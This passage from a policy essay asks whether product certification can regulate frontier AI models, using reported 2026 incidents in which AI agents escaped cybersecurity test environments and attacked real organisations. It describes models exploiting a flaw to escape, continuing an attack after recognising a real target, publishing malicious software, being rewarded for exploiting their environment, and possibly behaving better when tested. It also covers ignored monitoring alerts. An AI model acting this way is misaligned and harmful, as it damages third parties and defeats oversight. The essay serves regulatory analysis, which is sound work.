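In 2022 the Council wanted to give general-purpose models a CE mark. Legislators dropped that plan but could still return to it. Certification works well for the toy truck because the truck stays the same after its test, its purpose is obvious and engineers agree on how to test for choking. The truck also harms nobody before it ships, and a laboratory can learn what it needs from one specimen. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, meet these conditions much less well. In the summer of 2026 two developers disclosed incidents that tested several of these conditions at once.

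### The escapes of summer 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company had been testing, with reduced safeguards, how well the models could attack computer networks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

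The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* summarises the company's technical report. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, much of it within 13 hours. A team at OpenAI had already noticed in late May that models were reaching the internet from their test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment when their proper tools failed.

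The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. In six of them, its Claude models had reached the internet and entered the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each model was asked to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of information, and was told it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment, it did have access, and it treated the real computers it found as part of the exercise.

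The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that it had reached a real company and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had an open connection and did not try to escape. OpenAI's models, by contrast, exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape.

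According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a similar test.

### Does the law apply before release?

Product law generally applies once a maker places a product on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) of the AI Act likewise excludes research, testing and development before that point. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers therefore argue that the escapes fall outside the Act. Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which never reached the market, and weaker for any model that a company had released before running the test.

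Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, and the escaped agents affected the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a provider does outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended purpose. Neither company meant to test outside the laboratory, so the Commission probably can't rely on this exception.

Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety testing organisation Apollo Research, makes a better argument for applying the law in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. A company can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. According to recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. The Act could therefore cover an unreleased model that a developer's European staff used in their daily work. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It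 to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

This argument has limits too. Recital 97 excludes purely internal processes that are not essential to providing others with a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A company that only tests a model has arguably not put it into service. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, the Commission would also have to show a connection with the EU.

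Another exemption, in Article 2(6), covers AI that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small experiments under controlled conditions from work on a product. On that reading, a small model that researchers train to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps develop the company's next commercial model would not. Pistillo admits that the distinction is unclear, because the same discovery can serve both research and product development.

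The European Commission told Soares that providers' duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main training run until retirement. If a model eventually goes on sale, the Commission can hold the company responsible for how it developed the model, but the duties are harder to apply to a model that never goes on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" and that experts have reached no clear consensus on models still in testing.

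The Commission has nonetheless begun to use its powers. By September it had sent providers general requests for information on security, outside testing and monitoring, before the October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Constantin. The Commission says it also convened its scientific panel on 9 October for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents.

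By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal investigation. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reported that proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They also said the Commission wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations in the EU.

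Both companies could also point out that the incidents they disclosed in July happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied at the time, so this would be an argument against a fine rather than against finding a breach.

### A product that keeps changing

A certificate covers the version that the assessor examined. Anthropic's incidents between April and July 2026 involved three different models. If an assessment took nine months and a company replaced its model every three months, the certified model would be three versions old by the time the certificate arrived.

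The risk can change even if the model does not. A model that can only answer questions can't break into a server, but the same model might if the company gives it a command line and an internet connection. Companies also adjust the safeguards around their models. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tightened its isolation of test environments and used more computing power to monitor the models' reasoning.

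Regulators of other products have ways to handle changes. In aviation, an approved manufacturer may sign off minor design changes itself, while major ones need the authority's approval. The AI Act similarly lets providers of learning systems describe planned changes in advance. To apply this approach to frontier models, regulators would have to define what counts as a major change. A definition based on the computation used for an update would miss new tools and permissions, which require no training.

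### A model without a purpose

An assessor can judge the stroke-detection device by how well it detects strokes. A frontier model has no comparable purpose, so the Code of Practice starts from hazards instead. Certification could do the same, just as a car's crash test does not depend on where the owner plans to drive.

However, unlike a crash, which is always harmful, the ability to find security flaws helps people defend networks as well as attack them. In Anthropic's tests, breaking into a computer was the correct answer inside the simulation but an attack outside it. An assessor who examined only the model's skill could not have told the two apart. A certificate could state how capable the model is, but whether that capability is acceptable depends on who will use the model, with what safeguards, and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

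### What a test can show

Testing can prove that a frontier model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't prove that the model is unable to, because a tester with better tools or more time might succeed where the first one failed.

Dangerous behaviour may also be rare. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or one in 23,501. An assessor who read 3,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 12% chance of finding any of the six. Four of them came from a single exercise, so an assessor using different exercises might have run far more tests and found no bad runs.

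A model may also recognise a test and behave better during it than in ordinary use. A pass then proves little, as with Volkswagen's diesel cars, which ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road. Anthropic's incidents involved the opposite mistake of taking a real environment for a simulation. Mythos 5 noted in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026. Because a model's conduct can depend on such guesses, an assessor can't infer from a good test result how the model would have behaved if it had guessed differently.

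More realistic tests would reduce this problem, but they can be dangerous. Anthropic points out that internet access makes a test both more realistic and riskier. A notified body that tested a frontier model would have to contain it, whereas a careless toy-testing laboratory endangers hardly anyone. Outside assessment does not guarantee safe testing, since the connection Claude used was in an environment supplied by a specialist evaluator.

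### What outsiders can find out

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. But according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excluded the warnings of late May and 27 June, which an assessor of the company's procedures would most want to examine. Unlike a notified body, neither organisation had a legal right to the documents it needed.

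The AI Office does have legal powers, but only 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe.

Anthropic did not discover its own incidents until July, about three months after the first, and the first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. A frontier developer may be best placed to assess its own model, but it can't predict the model's behaviour the way a toymaker can predict when a wheel will come off.

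### How other industries approve what they can't fully test

These difficulties don't make certification impossible, because regulators already approve aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations. A failure that would destroy a large airliner must be extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers can't demonstrate this through test flights, because a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years, so they analyse how each part can fail and duplicate the critical ones. For software, they follow strict development procedures that the authority can check.

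Medicines regulators approve some drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work. They rely on trials in patients and keep collecting reports of side effects after approval. Nuclear regulators act before anything is sold, since a company needs permission to build or operate a reactor. A similar permission rule for AI would cover the training and internal testing that the AI Act may not reach.

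All three industries have advantages that frontier developers lack. Engineers can calculate how a wing bends, regulators approve a medicine for particular illnesses, and a power station operates at a fixed site. A public authority can also refuse approval in each industry, so their approval systems are closer to licensing than to the CE mark.

Their approval systems can also fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. The aircraft's new flight-control software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The regulator had not fully understood how the software worked, and this problem would be at least as serious with a frontier model.

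Still, some of the methods could transfer to AI without anyone declaring a model safe. An auditor of OpenAI's management system could have asked who had the authority to stop an evaluation and which alerts required them to stop it. The auditor could then have used documentation to check the answers against what happened on 27 June. Accreditation could require outside evaluators to prove that their test environments are secure before they handle a frontier model.

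Developers could also report near misses, as aviation professionals in the EU must do for certain events even if nobody was hurt. The Code of Practice bases its reporting deadlines on the harm that occurred. When OpenAI's agents filled a dormant German wiki with their own posts, the incident fitted none of the Code's categories cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission had received a report from OpenAI but would not give the date. OpenAI had not reported an earlier incident in May, in which its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Soares writes that the Act required OpenAI to report it, although the dispute over research also affects that question.

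### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The operator writes the case and the regulator looks for gaps in it. British regulators have long relied on safety cases for nuclear plants, and Britain extended the method to offshore oil after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

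A developer could write one before a dangerous test. The main claim might be that the test won't harm anyone outside the company. The table lists three claims needed to support it and how each would have fared in 2026.

| Supporting claim | Evidence a regulator could demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment has no route to the internet | A check by someone who did not build it | Anthropic and Irregular both believed this, wrongly |
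| Staff will notice quickly if a model finds a route | A drill in which a tester opens a route on purpose | Anthropic noticed about three months after the first incident |
| Staff will stop the test after an alert | A written rule and records of earlier alerts | OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue |

This method does not need a fixed product, a general purpose or a sale. It also lets the developer choose its evidence, which suits a field without agreed tests. But the company that writes the case wants it to succeed and may not think of the danger that matters most.

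Britain's Royal Air Force had a safety case for its Nimrod surveillance aircraft, but one of the planes caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people involved had assumed from the outset that the aircraft was safe. A regulator of AI safety cases would therefore need staff who can find flaws the developer overlooked, so relying on safety cases makes the shortage of experts more serious.

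### The system-safety objection

System safety is an engineering discipline that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of technology, people and organisations. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies it to AI and argues that safety can never be designed into a model alone. Dobbe calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and distinguishes safety from reliability. Anthropic's tests illustrate the distinction, since Claude reliably did what the exercise asked and this led to a series of break-ins.

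Those incidents fit his argument well. They required a capable model, instructions that set no boundaries, an open connection, a misunderstanding between two companies and poor monitoring. A product standard for the model could have covered only the first of these. A CE mark on the model might even do harm if firms that built on it, such as the maker of the CV-screening tool, assumed that someone had already established it was safe.

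Dobbe also draws on the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts. It concluded that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and that developers lack the quantitative risk estimates or guarantees available in other safety-critical fields. He sees these findings as a reason to change the approach rather than wait for better model tests.

Checks on models can still be useful despite his objection. OpenAI's training had rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, and such behavior can carry over into every product that uses the model. Thousands of firms may build on one model, and no authority could examine all their systems. A check on the developer would let regulators find a shared fault once. It can complement checks on each use, as long as nobody treats it as proof that those uses are safe.

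### Audits and approval in the United States

American lawmakers and companies have proposed several other designs. Some draw on product certification, in which an assessor checks a product or its maker against requirements. Others draw on licensing, which forbids an activity until a public authority permits it.

| Design | Status in December 2026 | Who checks, and when | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
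| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Independent auditors, every year | Certification |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors | Certification |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Federal regulator, before release | Licensing |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Proposal | Outside testers and the government, from training onwards | Mostly licensing |

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. These audits resemble a notified body's periodic audits of a quality management system. Their weakness is that a company can release several models between audits, but they are well suited to finding habits that persist from one model to the next, such as ignoring alerts.

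Under the White House accord, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start without agreed criteria. The companies also hire their own auditors, as the clients of notified bodies do, and no law requires them to continue. But the accord's first deadline is three months after signing, a far shorter lead time than for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

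Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models, according to the news site Transformer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards licensing by requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. The company would have to convince the regulator in advance, whereas otherwise the regulator would have to prove a danger afterwards. Critics of licensing object that officials may lack the expertise to judge, that delays keep useful models from the public, and that large companies can bear the cost more easily than small ones. Approval before release also wouldn't have covered OpenAI's research model, because the company didn't release it.

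The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would partly fill that gap by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator places resident inspectors at power stations. Like notified bodies, the evaluators could grow too familiar with the companies. The OECD's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Spurs US 'AI Kill Switch' Legislation* (2026) describes a separate bipartisan proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down or throttle dangerous models. That is closer to a market surveillance authority's power to withdraw a product, and it works only if officials learn of the danger in time.

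In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic chief executive Amodei proposes combining mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, which are familiar from certification, with a government power to block risky training. He also wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would address internal use, which approval before release does not. But someone would have to define "much stronger", and a fixed wait could be too short for a thorough assessment or needlessly long for a harmless model. Developers in other countries would not have to wait unless their governments adopted the same rule.

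David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic would find the requirements easier to meet than a small rival. The leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September, which suggests that he was not simply seeking an advantage over them. But they also run large companies, so their support does not resolve the concern about smaller competitors.

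When journalists asked the European Commission about Amodei's September proposal, a spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Yet the AI Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model only if it is on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also respond to an order by saying it had shut the model down and was using another. He thinks regulators should specify which safeguards they can demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until its developer has solved the problem.
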